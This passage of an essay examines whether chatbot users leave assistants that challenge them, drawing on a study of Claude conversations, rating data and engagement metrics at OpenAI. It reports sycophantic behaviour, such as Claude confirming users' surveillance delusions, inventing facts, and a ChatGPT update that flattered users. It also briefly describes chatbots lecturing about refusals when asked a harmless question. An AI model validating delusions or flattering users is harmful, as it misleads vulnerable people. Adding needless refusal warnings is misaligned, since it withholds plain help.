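If companies can't easily tell who leaves, they may rely on ratings, which can reward conversations that harm the user. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could give the user false beliefs, or that the user handed moral judgments or important personal decisions to the chatbot.

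Even the most common kind of severe case, in which Claude might confirm a delusion or invent facts, occurred in only about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases made up roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software. When users' beliefs were at risk, the usual cause was sycophantic validation. For example, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" when users said that relatives or intelligence agencies were secretly watching them.

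The researchers classified more than 500,000 other conversations, which users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether they put the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions at risk.

Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or accepted moral judgments that weren't theirs. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers often identified these cases because the user expressed regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising. Someone who regretted a message a week later and never told Claude would not have been in this group. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversation above average, but people can't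 mark a chatbot down for misleading them if they don't know that it has.

The ratings have other limits. Anthropic notes that people who rate conversations may not be typical users and probably rate ones that were unusually good or bad. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody offered the same users a more challenging reply for comparison. A thumbs-up also doesn't show whether the person came back.

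A company that trained its chatbot directly on such ratings would risk teaching it to give more disempowering answers. But Sharma and colleagues found that one of Anthropic's own preference models, which score answers during training, did not strongly favour these answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into giving disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to pick the best. This did not substantially change the rate of disempowering replies. Training with this preference model would therefore have done little to worsen the problem, but would not have fixed it.

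### Where leaving seems likeliest

There are no public data on how often people leave after a chatbot disagrees with them, or on how this varies by subject. Other evidence gives some reason to expect people to leave more often in certain situations.

Emotional support is probably one setting where users abandon assistants that challenge them, because they came for comfort and got criticism. The #Keep4o posts show how strongly some users feel about a warm manner. New users seem more likely to leave than long-time users, who may protest but stay.

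Users probably also abandon assistants that challenge them on subjects tied to their identity, such as politics and religion. In the political experiments, participants thought the chatbots that challenged them were highly biased. Someone who thinks a chatbot is biased has a reason to distrust everything it says, not just the answer they disliked. Many of the Reddit posts about Grok 3 also discussed the politics of Elon Musk, whose company makes it, so users may decide which political side a chatbot is on before it disagrees with them.

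In casual use, or when they didn't ask for an opinion, people have little to gain from a correction and can easily open another chatbot. Someone who asks how far an arrow will fly, and first has to read about what the chatbot won't do, loses time and learns nothing from it. Small irritations like this could drive away more people than a single serious disagreement.

People seem to welcome challenge where they soon discover that empty agreement is worthless. A programmer whose assistant approves faulty code will see the program fail. Reddit users liked Claude 4 largely because it was useful for coding. This shows that a chatbot can become more popular by doing good work, though it doesn't prove that programmers like being contradicted. The Kenyan clinicians who used AI Consult also tolerated its frequent alerts.

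These groups overlap, because the same person may want blunt criticism of her code and sympathy about her sister. A company that judged her by her conversations about code could easily misjudge what she wants when she talks about her sister.

### What return rates leave out

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of ChatGPT's success at OpenAI. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

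Companies also have commercial reasons to make chatbots reliable. Reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025. The company was also publicly embarrassed by an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. People who use a chatbot for work will stop paying for it if its mistakes cost them more than it saves.

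However, companies see the benefits of pleasing people sooner and can measure them more easily. Suppose a company tries a more flattering version of its chatbot on a million people, and the share who return each day rises from 50% to 51%. The company will notice those 10,000 extra daily users within a week. If the same version seriously harms one user in 100,000, ten people suffer, perhaps months later, and the return rate looks the same. To count such harm, the company has to look for it separately. OpenAI says it now treats problems with a model's behaviour as a possible reason to block a release, even when trials with users go well.

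A falling return rate can also be a good sign. If a chatbot persuades a woman to call her sister after a quarrel and they make up, she has no reason to discuss it again. If it keeps telling her that she was right, she may keep coming back. OpenAI's spokesperson told the reporters that returning users show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is often true, but in a study by OpenAI and MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

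To find out whether disagreement drives people away, a company would have to randomly assign users to versions of the same model that differ only in how readily they disagree. It would then have to publish how many people in each group were still using the chatbot after several months, and how many had cancelled. OpenAI already runs trials that track how people use new versions, so it could probably do this. The results would have to be broken down by subject, because otherwise a customer who keeps her subscription for coding but takes her family quarrels to a more agreeable chatbot would count as someone who stayed.
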